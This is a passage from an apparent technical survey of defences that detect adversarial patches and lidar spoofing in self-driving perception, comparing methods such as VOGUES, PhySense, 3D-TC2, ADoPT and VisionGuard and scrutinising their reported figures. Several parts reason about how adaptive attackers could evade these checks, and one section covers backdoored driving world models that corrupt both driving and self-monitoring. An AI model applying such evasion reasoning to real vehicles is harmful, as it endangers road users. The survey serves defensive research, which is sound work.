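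Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, raise this problem and propose a different check. The team includes all five of PercepGuard's designers. VOGUES tests whether every tracked object has the visible parts that such an object should have, and whether every group of parts belongs to a tracked object. It works in five steps:

1. A set of networks separate from the car's own detector finds the objects in the frame and crops the image tightly around each one.
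2. A pose-estimation network, the kind of software that locates a person's joints in a photograph, marks the parts. For a pedestrian these are the head, torso and limbs, and for a car the bumpers, roof and wheels.
3. The software groups the parts into one set per object and finds the best one-to-one pairing between these sets and the tracker's boxes.
4. It raises an alarm if a box or a set of parts has no partner, or if the two classes differ.
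5. If everything matches, an LSTM checks that the parts move relative to each other over time as they should for that class.

Different attacks produce different mismatches:

| Attack | What VOGUES finds |
|---|---|
| Hijacked track | A box without parts, and parts without a box |
| Hidden object, or a tracker that the attack has disabled | Parts without a box |
| Misclassified object | Parts of one class inside a box of another |
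| False object that also looks real to people | A box with matching parts, so no alarm |

VOGUES can therefore detect objects that an attack has hidden, which PercepGuard cannot do. It does this by running a second perception system alongside the first, rather than by comparing frames, and it fails if the attack hides the object from both. Muller and colleagues chose networks whose weaknesses differ from those of ordinary detectors and trackers, so that one pattern would be less likely to fool both systems by accident.

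The VOGUES paper reports that the system detected 99.49% of digital attacks and about 94% of physical ones, for an average of 96.78%. The false positive rate was 1.78% in driving scenes and 2.98% in surveillance video. The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which is higher than both and so must include other tests. The abstract and introduction don't state whether these rates are per frame, per track or per video. If they are per frame, 1.78% would mean far more false alarms than PercepGuard's 5% of tracks.

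An adaptive attacker might project a realistic pedestrian into the hijacked box so that the box contains parts to match. But the real pedestrian's parts would still be visible with no box around them, so VOGUES would raise an alarm. The attacker would also have to suppress or move the real parts smoothly enough to pass the LSTM's check.

Muller and colleagues use the strength of the perturbation to measure how much harder this makes the attack. They report in their abstract that the adaptive perturbation is 30 times the strength established in earlier work on attacking trackers, and in their introduction that it is 49.9% stronger than a non-adaptive attack. The baselines differ, so both figures could be right, but only if the non-adaptive attack was about 20 times stronger than those in the earlier work. The difference matters to an attacker with a projector, since one that is 50% brighter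 is easy to buy and one that is 30 times brighter is not. Either way, they claim that evasion takes a stronger perturbation, not that it is impossible. FlyTrap, a later attack covered in the section on steady attacks, has been tested against both VOGUES and PercepGuard.

### Reasoning over the whole scene

PercepGuard treats each object alone and VOGUES mainly checks one object against its own parts. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) designed PhySense to use the relations between objects as well. It first places every object in a common 3D space, with a position, size, velocity and acceleration. It then collects three kinds of evidence about what each object is:

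- Its texture and physical dimensions, which Bayes' rule converts into a probability for each class.
- Its behaviour, such as turning right. A neural network recognises this from the object's path, and Yu's group trained it on driving recordings that people had labelled by hand, because existing datasets had no such labels.
- Its interactions with other objects, such as one car trailing another, which PhySense identifies with fixed rules.

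PhySense combines the evidence with a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels connected items jointly. Each object is a node in a graph and each interaction is an edge. The model scores possible sets of labels by how well each label fits its object and how well pairs of labels fit the interaction between them. Suppose a patch makes the detector label a car "person", but the object is four metres long and keeps a steady gap behind a truck. Its size and its interaction with the truck would both fit "car" better, so PhySense could correct the label as well as raise an alarm. To fool PhySense, an attacker would have to falsify several kinds of evidence at once.

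Yu and colleagues report that PhySense detected over 99% of attacks and corrected 98% of labels on average on nuScenes, KITTI and simulated drives in Carla. They also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours and found similar results, with a slight drop when objects blocked each other. To test whether the defence disturbs driving, they compared the car's path with and without PhySense, and the two differed by less than 3 centimetres on average in each direction. They also claim that PhySense withstands adaptive attacks. Their project page lists the false positive rate among the measurements but gives no figure for it.

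### Motion and appearance in one network

In *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026) report false positive rates for PhySense and PercepGuard from their own tests. They argue that both defences analyse motion and appearance separately and combine them too late. Their own defence lets motion and appearance influence each other inside one network.

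The network receives the detector's internal features for each object and nine numbers describing the object's motion: its position on the ground, its length, width and height, and its velocity and acceleration in two directions. It encodes these numbers twice, once to capture smooth trends and once for rapid jitter. A transformer then uses each encoding to select the visual features that best match it. If the smooth motion and the jitter lead to conflicting visual features, the network adjusts how it weighs the object's appearance.

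At the end, one classifier estimates the object's class from appearance and another estimates it from motion. Liu and colleagues measure the disagreement between the two as an "energy":

E = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to a class, and the sum runs over all the classes. If E is above 0.2, the defence treats the object as attacked and uses the class based on motion. The following invented cases use only two classes:

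| Appearance: car / person | Motion: car / person | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.08 | No alarm, label "car" |
| 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 2.51 | Alarm, label changed to "car" |
| 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.09 | No alarm, label "person" |

In the last case the two classifiers favour different classes, but neither is confident, so the defence raises no alarm. PercepGuard's rule would raise one whenever the classes differ. Using the energy should reduce false alarms in unclear scenes, but an attack could then succeed by making the classifiers unsure instead of making them agree.

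Liu's group tested the defences on nuScenes with large RP2 patches, which they added to the recorded video digitally:

| Defence | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 86.3% | 73.1% | 23.6% |
| PhySense | 91.5% | 86.5% | 8.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' own | 93.5% | 92.1% | 4.1% |

PercepGuard and PhySense both did worse here than in their designers' own tests, and PercepGuard's false positive rate was nearly five times as high. Liu's group, like Feng's, was comparing rival methods with its own. The attacks and dataset also differed from those in PercepGuard's original tests, so a drop is not surprising.

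The false positive rates in this study are difficult to interpret. The 21,763 nuScenes test cases are described as clips of single objects in the text but as frames in a table heading. The rates also change with the attack. On nuScenes, the rate for the new defence is 4.1% with large RP2 patches, 5.5% with small ones and 12.5% under the strongest adaptive attack, although the energy threshold was supposed to keep it below 5%. A patch shouldn't affect cases that have no patch, so either the settings changed between tests or the "attack-free" cases came from scenes that contained an attack.

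Ordinary driving can also cause alarms. In attack-free tracks the energy usually stayed near 0.05, but sharp braking briefly pushed it to the threshold or slightly over it. Energy stayed high for much longer under RP2, so requiring several high-energy frames in a row would remove some of these false alarms but delay the warning. Pedestrians and bicycles were harder to check than buses and trucks because their normal motion is more erratic and overlaps more with the motion of attacked objects.

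For the adaptive tests, Liu's group gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and the defence, but no control over the tracker. They tried three strategies:

- Smoothing the boxes' motion from frame to frame cut the share of attacks detected from 93.5% to 80.5%.
- Suppressing the jitter that the network looks for cut it to 78.4%.
- Pushing the appearance classifier towards the false class while minimising the energy, so that the motion classifier would agree, cut it to 76.1%.

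In the last case the defence corrected 72.4% of labels, down from 92.1%. They argue that a patch strong enough to change the class also makes the boxes jitter, while a smoother attack loses some of its effect. Their results partly fit this, since the energy under adaptive attack stayed near the threshold and did not return to normal. But nearly a quarter of the attacks went undetected. The tests also used digital patches on recorded video, so they don't show how much jitter a real patch would cause.

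The explanation for using both encodings of motion is weaker. Liu's group write that the defence misses more attacks without the jitter encoding and raises more false alarms without the smooth one. In their RP2 results, removing either encoding raises the false positive rate above 20%, and removing the jitter encoding causes more false alarms and fewer misses than removing the smooth one. Both encodings help, but not in the separate ways the group describe.

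Liu's group also tested whether a carmaker could move the defence to another detector without retraining the defence. On BDD100K with medium RP2 patches, it detected 93.6% of attacks with YOLOv8, the detector it was trained on, and 84.2% with Faster R-CNN, while the false positive rate rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. The defence therefore missed more than twice as many attacks and raised more than twice as many false alarms with Faster R-CNN, though Liu's group call the drop small.

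## Comparing the predicted next frame with the real one

AdvIT estimates optical flow from the current frame, so an attacker who controls that frame has some influence over the pseudo-frame. A check can avoid this by forecasting the frame from earlier ones alone and measuring how far the real frame departs from the forecast. The forecast can be an image, a map of where objects should be, or a few numbers such as an object's position and speed. Most versions do the following at each frame:

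1. Predict the next observation from the last few, and often from the car's own actions as well.
2. Compare the prediction with what the sensors then record, which gives the residual.
3. Divide the residual by the error that the predictor expects to make, so that a hard scene counts for less.
4. Average the result over a short window, so that one bad frame does not cause an alarm.
5. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set on attack-free data.

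*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), for example, describes a monitor for robots whose network outputs a predicted state and a standard deviation. Suppose such a network expects the car ahead to be 12.0 metres away, and the sensors measure 12.9. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, the residual is 4.5 standard deviations, which looks alarming. If it is 0.6 metres, the same residual is 1.5 standard deviations and looks ordinary. Step 3 therefore reduces false alarms, but an attacker could exploit it by making the predictor unsure.

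Designs differ most in what they compare. Comparing whole images is a poor choice against roadside attacks because a patch covers so little of the picture. A sign 30 pixels wide fills about 0.5% of an image 416 pixels square. If the prediction is wrong by 100 brightness levels at every pixel of the sign, the mean squared error rises by about 52, the same as for an error of about 7 levels at every pixel of the image. A small change in the light could raise it by as much. The first three systems below instead compare actions, objects and clusters of points.

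### Visual foresight in Atari games

The idea of catching adversarial inputs this way comes from work on video games. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, started from networks that play Atari games by choosing an action from the last four frames. For each game they trained a second network, on a million frames of play, to predict the next frame from past frames and the player's past actions. The check then gives the playing network both the real frame and the predicted one, and compares the two sets of action probabilities:

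D = Σ |probability of the action given the real frame − probability given the predicted frame|.

If D exceeds a threshold, the check treats the real frame as adversarial. Suppose a policy gives "brake" a probability of 0.05, "coast" 0.15 and "accelerate" 0.80 on the real frame, but 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 on the predicted one. Then D is 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.75, or 1.6 out of a possible 2. This check has an advantage over comparing pixels, because a new roadside advertisement would change the image but probably not the action, so it would cause no alarm.

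Lin's group attacked half of the frames in each of five games, using three published attack algorithms. They counted only the attacks that changed the player's action, since including failed attacks would have made the detector look better than it was. Their check compared favourably with three detectors that look at one image at a time. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image, and its design was nearly the same as their predictor's. The check also kept working when the attack ran for 200 frames in a row.

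How well the method works depends on the predictor. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test in the game Pong with less fully trained predictors, detection got worse as the prediction error grew. They say the method suits games and controlled settings such as indoor robotics. Extending it to the open world is not trivial, they say, because appearances vary widely and the immediate future is uncertain. Both difficulties clearly apply to driving.

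Their attacker knew the playing network but not the check. They argue that an attacker who knew both would face a harder task, because nobody can change the stored past frames afterwards. Such an attacker would have to start earlier than necessary, or find past frames from which the predictor generates an adversarial image. They knew of no frame predictor that could generate such an image. They also argue that perturbations already in past frames do little harm, because the attacker designed them to fool the playing network and not the predictor.

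That argument is plausible for their attacks, which changed each pixel by less than one brightness level out of 255. It is less plausible for a printed patch because, as with AdvIT's pseudo-frames, a good predictor would carry the patch into the next frame. The policy would then make the same mistake on both images, and D would stay small.

When the check raises an alarm, the player acts on the predicted frame instead of the real one. In the games, this kept scores high even when a large share of frames were attacked. On a road, it could be dangerous. If a child steps out from behind a van, the predicted frame contains no child, so a good policy would brake on the real frame but not on the predicted one. D would be large enough to raise an alarm, and the car would act on the predicted frame and keep driving.

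### Lidar objects without a past

Lidar gives a predictor an easier task than a camera, since it measures where things are and does not depend on the light. It is also open to a particular attack. An attacker can fire laser pulses back at the sensor so that it records points where there is nothing, and an object detector may report a "ghost" car there. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, look for such ghosts with a method called 3D-TC2. It rests on the idea that a real object has a history:

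1. An object detector finds boxes in the current lidar sweep.
2. In parallel, a network called MotionNet takes the 20 previous sweeps and predicts a map of the current scene from above. It labels each cell of the map as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background.
3. The software projects the detector's boxes onto the map.
4. For each box, it finds the most common label among the cells inside. If that label differs from the detector's class, it raises an alarm.

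A ghost that has just appeared has no history, so the cells inside its box should mostly say "background".

To test 3D-TC2, researchers added a fake object about 8 metres ahead of the car in each of 362 sweeps from the nuScenes driving recordings. With either of two object detectors, 3D-TC2 caught just over 98% of the fake cars that had fooled the detector. Its recall, which the paper describes as how well the check identifies both spoofed and genuine objects, was about 91% to 92%. The paper gives no false positive rate.

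The headline speed of 41 checks a second comes from adding 5 milliseconds for the comparison to the networks' published running times, and it applies only to the faster of the two detectors. The slower one takes 50 milliseconds by itself, which would allow about 18 checks a second.

The results for smaller objects are much weaker. 3D-TC2 caught 57% of fake pedestrians with one detector and 47% with the other. For cyclists the figures were 95% and 46%, but the 95% may overstate how well the check separates fake cyclists from real ones. In attack-free sweeps, only about 1% to 10% of the cells inside cyclist boxes carried the label "bike". If MotionNet rarely recognises a real cyclist, the check would flag most cyclists, real or fake. You and colleagues attribute the poor results to MotionNet, which correctly classifies about 77% of pedestrians and about 19% of cyclists.

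All the test attacks lasted for one sweep. An ordinary tracker would already discard most of these, since with the settings that Jia et al. recommend, an object has to persist for 0.2 seconds, or about four nuScenes sweeps, before it is passed to the planner. Ghosts that persist matter more, and after a few sweeps they have a history, as real objects do. You et al. leave these attacks to future work. They also expect the check to miss an adversarial object that stays hidden from the detector throughout the approach.

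### Checking points instead of boxes

3D-TC2 depends on two networks that find small objects difficult. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, avoid both by working on the raw lidar points. Their method uses scene flow, the three-dimensional counterpart of optical flow, and goes through these steps:

1. It estimates how each point moves between successive sweeps. It does this by fitting a small neural network afresh each time, with a penalty that makes neighbouring points move together.
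2. It uses the estimates to shift the points of the last ten sweeps to where they should be now.
3. It merges these shifted points with the new sweep and groups nearby points into clusters.
4. It deletes every cluster that contains any of the shifted points, because something was there before.
5. It raises an alarm if enough remains, since what is left consists only of new points.

Cho's group first tried a standard measure of the distance between two sets of points, which averaged 0.11 for attack-free sweeps and 0.13 for attacked ones. A refinement of that measure averaged 0.47 for both. Their cluster measure separated the two much better, averaging 4.31 for attack-free sweeps and 35.34 for attacked ones, and they set the threshold at 15.

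They also retested 3D-TC2 on the data that its designers had used, with up to 200 false points per object, and this time counted false alarms:

| Share of sweeps that raise an alarm | 3D-TC2, first detector | 3D-TC2, second detector | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fake car | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| With a fake cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% | 98.3% |
| With a fake pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% | 95.2% |
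| With no attack | 20.7% | 19.6% | 4.5% |

3D-TC2 detected 98% of attacks but also raised a false alarm on about one in five attack-free sweeps. CARLO, an older defence that looks at one sweep at a time, flagged 47% of attack-free sweeps and 48% to 49% of attacked ones, so it did no better than chance. Like other comparisons in this field, the retest was done by the designers of a rival method.

The ADoPT figures also somewhat overstate how well it would work on a car. For attacks with at most 64 false points, which are harder to see, it caught 85.4% of fake cars and falsely flagged 9.3% of attack-free sweeps. But Cho and colleagues chose different settings for each kind of attack to get the best trade-off between the two rates, and a car does not know which attack to expect. If it ran both settings and the rates carried over, it would falsely flag between 9.3% and 13.8% of attack-free sweeps.

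Speed is a more serious problem. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds per check. A car at 25 mph covers about 23 metres in that time, and the test ghosts in the first set of attacks were about 8 metres ahead. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

ADoPT also has trouble with ghosts that persist. Once a ghost has appeared in one sweep, it is part of the history, so step 4 would delete its cluster in the next sweep and the alarm would stop. Cho and colleagues suggest erasing the false points as soon as the check finds them, so that the ghost looks new every time. This could work, but at ten sweeps a second about 20 more sweeps arrive before the first check finishes, and the software would have to hold those back or clean them afterwards. If the check misses the ghost in its first sweep, nothing is erased and the ghost stays in the history. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for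 lidar attacks, is closer to what a car would face. It keeps a phantom vehicle in place for 32 sweeps, about 3.2 seconds, and describes this as within reach of existing spoofing equipment. A check that reacted only to the first appearance would flag one of those 32 sweeps.

Most of ADoPT's failures occur when the false points touch a real object and the clustering joins the two. The team considers this fairly harmless because the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. But false points on the side of a parked car would not be harmless, because they could make the parked car seem to extend into the lane.

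### Turning residuals into evidence

The methods described so far set their thresholds by trial and error. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a statistical method instead. Their score measures how much a frame differs from the training images, for example by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, rather than how much it differs from a predicted frame. But the method works with any score, including next-frame prediction error.

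The first part is conformal calibration, in which the designer scores a set of ordinary images held out from training. A new frame's p-value is the share of these images that scored at least as high. If 3 out of 100 did, p is 0.03. Ordinary frames should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while strange frames should have small ones.

The second part combines the p-values of N frames into one number:

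M = ∫ (ε × p₁^(ε−1)) × … × (ε × p_N^(ε−1)) dε, for ε from 0 to 1.

Each factor works like a bet that the p-value will be small. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The integral averages over all values of ε, so nobody has to choose one. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, each bet is fair, and the expected value of M stays at its starting value of 1. Statisticians call such a quantity a martingale. These are the results for three invented sequences of four frames:

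| Sequence | p-values | M after four frames |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 0.60, 0.35, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.32 |
| One strange frame | 0.60, 0.01, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Four strange frames | 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | 121 |

One strange frame hardly matters, but four in a row multiply M by more than 100. Since M starts at 1 and every bet is fair, the chance that M reaches 121 in ordinary driving is at most 1 in 121.

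The two guarantees need different assumptions, and the one for a single frame is stronger. If the new frame and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the chance of a false alarm at p < 0.01 is at most about 1%, whatever score the designer uses. This limits the false positive rate per frame but not per run, and it does not guarantee that the check will catch an attack. The limit on M also requires the p-values of successive frames to be independent.

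Successive frames of a drive are far from independent. Suppose ten frames in a row are near copies of each other, as half a second of video at 20 frames a second might be, and the scene is slightly unusual, with p = 0.05 throughout. One ordinary scene in 20 is at least that unusual. The formula then gives M ≈ 2,100. If the frames were independent, a value that high would have at most a 1-in-2,100 chance of occurring, but here it occurs in about one scene in 20.

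Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that frames depend on each other and that M would keep rising even in ordinary driving. One of their two detectors therefore calculates M over a sliding window of 5 to 20 frames. They argue that successive frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise, so they can be treated as exchangeable. But nearly identical frames are exchangeable only with each other, and the p-values compare them with calibration images from other moments. As the example shows, the error can be large even in a ten-frame window. Their own thresholds also suggest a large error. For ten frames, they raised an alarm when the logarithm of M passed 12 or 14, and if they used natural logarithms, 12 means an M of about 160,000. They found these values by search, not from the theory. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025)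 cites two later conformal detectors designed for time series and dependent data.

The detectors still worked well in simulation. Of 200 drives towards a stopped car, 92 had heavier rain than the training data, which could make the perception network misjudge the distance and cause a crash. The detectors flagged all 92 and raised at most 2 false alarms in the other 108, depending on the settings. The average detection delay was 12 to 21 frames, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second.

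They also tested an attack that uses black lines painted on the road to pull an end-to-end driving policy off course. The autoencoder version flagged all 105 attacked drives, including 36 in which the car did not crash. This is one of the few tests of such a monitor against an attack, but the conditions favoured detection. The training images showed the same simulated road in two kinds of weather, so the lines were probably the most unusual thing in view. The researchers report no false-alarm count for this policy, and they leave open whether an attacker could design lines that fool both the policy and the detector.

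### Predicting a crash seconds ahead

A monitor may be useful even if it can't tell what is wrong, as long as it warns early that the car is about to fail. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) tested SelfOracle, a monitor designed to give such warnings, on three end-to-end steering networks in a driving simulator. The paper compared five ways of scoring a frame. Four used autoencoders that rebuild the current image, and the fifth used an LSTM that predicts the current image from the preceding ones.

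SelfOracle averages the squared error over all pixels and smooths it over several frames. It sets the alarm threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, to the errors on normal driving. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, say 5%, and SelfOracle places the threshold so that 5% of the area under the curve lies to its right.

The team ran 72 simulations, most of them with darkness, rain, snow or fog that the steering networks had never met. A prediction counted only if the alarm came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. These are the results for the best autoencoder and the next-frame predictor:

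| Scoring method | False alarm rate chosen | Failures predicted | False alarms in new conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Autoencoder | 1% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Next-frame predictor | 5% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Next-frame predictor | 1% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

The rates are per window of about three seconds. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a 1% false alarm rate in normal conditions, but in the detailed results the false alarm rate at that setting is 4.6%.

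The next-frame predictor probably did so badly here because of its threshold. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.915, against 0.924 for the autoencoder, so its residuals separated dangerous windows from safe ones almost as well. It raised no false alarms, although the designers had allowed for 5%, so the fitted threshold was much too high. Setting the threshold on normal drives held out from training, as conformal calibration does, might have closed most of the gap between the two detectors.

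Even at its best, SelfOracle raised 405 correct alarms in new conditions and 1,027 false ones. Stocco and colleagues report that predictions remained good up to six seconds ahead, but they warn that this may be partly because bad weather builds up smoothly in their simulator. None of the tests involved an attacker. A sudden attack would give less warning, and a small patch would barely change an error averaged over the whole picture.

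### What a large residual means

A residual measures how unexpected a frame is, and most unexpected things on a road are not attacks. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's attack-free drives, the score rose because the autoencoder could not reconstruct an ordinary speed-limit sign, then fell once the car had passed it. Rain, a tunnel or a failing camera can raise the residual for much longer.

This makes little difference if the car responds to every alarm by slowing down, which is sensible in fog and tolerable near a strange sign. It matters more when the alarm concerns one object. A ghost car 8 metres ahead and a child stepping out from behind a van both appear suddenly, with no history in earlier frames. The car should ignore the ghost and brake as hard as possible for the child, but ADoPT and 3D-TC2 receive the same evidence in both cases. You and colleagues recommend that the car put safety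 first and avoid a collision when the check might be wrong. That protects the child, but an attacker who wants the car to brake then succeeds whether or not the check raises an alarm.

Other evidence could sometimes distinguish a real child from a ghost. Only the child should appear in the camera image. A child who steps out from behind a van also comes from an area hidden from the lidar, whereas a ghost may appear on open road. The checks in this section use neither fact, though CARLO and similar defences check which points block others.

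### World models as the predictor

The predictors above were small networks built for one purpose. Researchers have since developed world models, larger networks that learn how a scene will change depending on what the vehicle or robot does. The prediction errors of these models could serve as residuals without extra training for the check. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes how this might work. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces the use of such errors to a 2006 proposal by Silva and colleagues, who used them to detect changes in an agent's surroundings.

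The more recent experiments deal mainly with natural anomalies and sensor faults:

- *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses a world model's surprise to reject unreliable sensor input in the Carla simulator. It reports more stable driving under noise and visual corruption.
- *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) runs a small world model on a DonkeyCar, a toy-sized self-driving racer. The model scores how unusual the camera images are, and the experiments cover darkness, blur, a bias and added latency.

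Neither of these shows how a world model would do against a patch. Published tests of driving world models as monitors for adversarial attacks are hard to find, though some may exist. The closest recent work with attacks is *AD²*, which was tested in Carla against blurring, electromagnetic interference and digitally added ghost objects. But it classifies pairs of frames as benign or as one of those three attacks, without predicting future frames.

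World models also bring a new weakness, because an attacker can target the predictor. *BadDreamer* (2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a particular trigger, in video world models for driving. In the systems it considers, the planned path depends on the future the world model predicts, so a corrupted model can make the car act on a false prediction. If the same model also supplied the residuals for a check, the driving and the check could fail together.

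An attacker may not need to tamper with the training. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) shows that small changes to the input image can make a world model encode a different state from the real one, although the tests used simulated control tasks, not driving, and gave the attacker full access to the model. Some world-model monitors measure the residual between encoded states. Under such an attack, they would compare the prediction with a state the attacker chose, and the attacker could choose one close to the prediction. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, considers a confidently wrong world model especially dangerous because it may approve unsafe actions. In 2017, Lin and colleagues could reasonably assume that an attack on the policy would not affect the predictor, but that assumption is harder to defend when the car uses the same model to drive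 and to check itself.

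## Checking the vehicle's own steering and speed

The ego vehicle's motion is much easier to forecast than what the previous section's predictors had to handle, a street in which a child can step out from behind a van. The vehicle's GPS receiver and inertial sensors (which measure acceleration and rotation) also report its motion many times a second without using images.

A camera attack affects the car's steering and speed measurements only by changing how the car drives, for example when the detector keeps losing a stop sign and the car slows in jerks. A check on these measurements can therefore detect the attack only after the car reacts.

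### Two forecasts and a running total

VisionGuard (2024), the check by Han and colleagues, does the following at each time step:

1. It corrects the sensor readings. A Kalman filter combines them with the state that physics predicts from the car's last position, speed, heading and acceleration. If physics predicts 9.8 metres per second, the sensors report 10.1 and the filter gives the sensors a weight of 0.3, the corrected speed is 0.3 × 10.1 + 0.7 × 9.8, or 9.89.
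2. It makes two forecasts with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values and of its own recent errors. The short-term forecast uses five past states spaced five frames apart to predict one state. The long-term forecast uses the last five states to predict the next five.
3. It measures how far the corrected state is from each forecast, which gives two residuals. If the short-term residual exceeds 0.2 and the long-term residual exceeds 0.4, it starts a warning.
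4. During the warning, it adds both residuals to a running total at every step. If the total passes a threshold, usually 10, it raises an alarm. If the caution interval, usually 50 steps, ends first, the total returns to zero.

After an alarm, the car ignores further commands from its planner and takes a safe action, such as slowing gradually to a stop.

The warning stage exists because ordinary driving also produces sudden residuals, for example when the car brakes for a red light. With a threshold of 10 and an interval of 50 steps, the two residuals together must average more than 0.2 per step to cause an alarm. These are invented examples:

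| What happens after the warning starts | Sum of the two residuals | Running total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car settles into smooth braking for a real sign | 0.7 for 5 steps, then 0.05 | 5.75 after 50 steps | Warning ends |
| The sign's detections come and go, and the car brakes and releases | 0.45 on average | Above 10 after 23 steps | Alarm |
| The same, but the car's reactions are milder | 0.15 on average | 7.5 after 50 steps | Warning ends |

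The forecasts must not follow the car's motion too closely. When Han's group predicted one step ahead from the five latest states, the forecast reproduced the jerky motion so well that attacked drives looked like attack-free ones. When they predicted five steps ahead from widely spaced states, the forecast was far off in both kinds of drive. The final design uses two forecasts that are compromises between these settings. The group fitted them to 100 simulated drives in which the car accelerated gradually, held its speed, steered and braked evenly. They do not list emergency stops, which also produce large residuals.

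### Results in simulation

In the LGSVL driving simulator, Han and colleagues ran each attack ten times, and their check raised an alarm in every attacked drive. The paper mentions nine attacks, but its table of detection rates has seven rows covering six methods. The running totals in that table range from 11.9 to 17.3, against a threshold of 10. AdvCam, which camouflages a sign as worn or stained, had the lowest total, and residuals about a sixth smaller would have kept the total below the threshold.

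They also repeated three of the attacks in nine settings, which included twilight, rain, fog, a damaged wet road and a sign turned 30 degrees towards the car. The detection rate was again 100%.

Another of their experiments suggests that attacked and attack-free drives overlap more than these results imply. They varied the alarm threshold over 20 attacked and 20 attack-free drives and got an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 to 0.93. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked drive scores higher than a randomly chosen attack-free one. At 0.86, the attack-free drive would score higher in about one pair in seven, so no threshold could have caught every attack without false alarms. The table with the 100% detection rates has no column for false positives.

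For comparison, the group ran two other defences on 45 drives per attack. PercepGuard, by Man and colleagues, checks box motion, and DetectorGuard provides mathematical guarantees against certain patches that hide objects.

| Defence | Hiding attack (SLAP) detected | Misclassification attack (ShapeShifter) detected | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 3.1 ms |
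| PercepGuard | 0% | 100% | 32 ms |
| DetectorGuard | 71.1% | 0% | 117.2 ms |

PercepGuard's 0% follows from its design, since a hidden sign has no track to check. Its 100% is harder to explain because the false label in this test was a speed-limit sign, which PercepGuard should hardly be able to tell from a stop sign. PercepGuard may have flagged these drives for some reason unrelated to the attack, in which case it might also have flagged attack-free signs. The comparison doesn't include a false positive rate for either rival, so it can't show whether this happened.

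### The road trial and the false alarms

In the road trial, Han's group drove a small unmanned vehicle towards printed stop signs on a closed campus road. Each approach started 10 metres away at 5 metres per second and lasted about two seconds. The vehicle had no GPS receiver and took its position from a detailed map. Over 30 runs, the check caught every adversarial sign. It raised no false alarms for a clean sign on the left and one in 30 runs (3.3%) for a clean sign on the right. With so few runs, the true rate for the right-hand sign could be from near zero to about 17%.

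The running totals for the adversarial signs in this trial were 7.1 and 8.3, depending on the side. Both are below the simulator's threshold of 10, so the trial must have used a lower one. This suggests a carmaker would have to set the threshold again for each vehicle and camera. The best caution interval also depends on speed. It was 100 steps in the simulated urban drives but 50 steps at 90 km/h.

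Bad weather causes false alarms because it makes the detector unsteady, and the car then drives as unsteadily as it would under attack. In simulation, the check tolerated light rain and fog, but heavy rain and dense fog each set off a false alarm. In 30 attack-free road videos, the only failure came from a very bumpy road that blurred the image. Han and colleagues propose improving perception and using software to remove rain and fog from images. Both would help, because the false positive rate depends on the detector as much as on the check.

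### A car that reacts smoothly

The method needs trusted motion sensors, a stationary adversarial object, and an unsteady attack. Han's group acknowledge that an attacker who kept the long-term residual below its threshold would never trigger a warning. They argue, citing Theorem 3.1 as partial support, that nobody has a satisfactory way to make an attack work consistently under physical conditions. For this reason, they did not test an attack designed to keep the car's motion smooth, though they did test different thresholds and caution intervals.

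Their answer assumes a harder task for the attacker than the check imposes. To avoid an alarm, a pattern only has to keep the car's reactions mild, as in the last row of the invented examples, and it can do that without fooling the detector in every frame. The tracker already helps the attacker by smoothing out short gaps in detection, and the controller smooths the motion further.

### Checking the motion estimate against the camera

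GPS and inertial sensors can themselves be attacked, for example with false satellite signals. Xu, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, reverse the comparison and use the camera to test the car's estimate of its own motion. Visual odometry is a technique that works out how a camera has moved by following fixed points in the scene. Their check has four steps:

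1. It finds keypoints, which are corners and edges that software can recognise again in the next frame.
2. It uses earlier frames to calculate where each keypoint is in three dimensions.
3. It shifts the points by the motion that the car's software reports, and projects them onto the new image.
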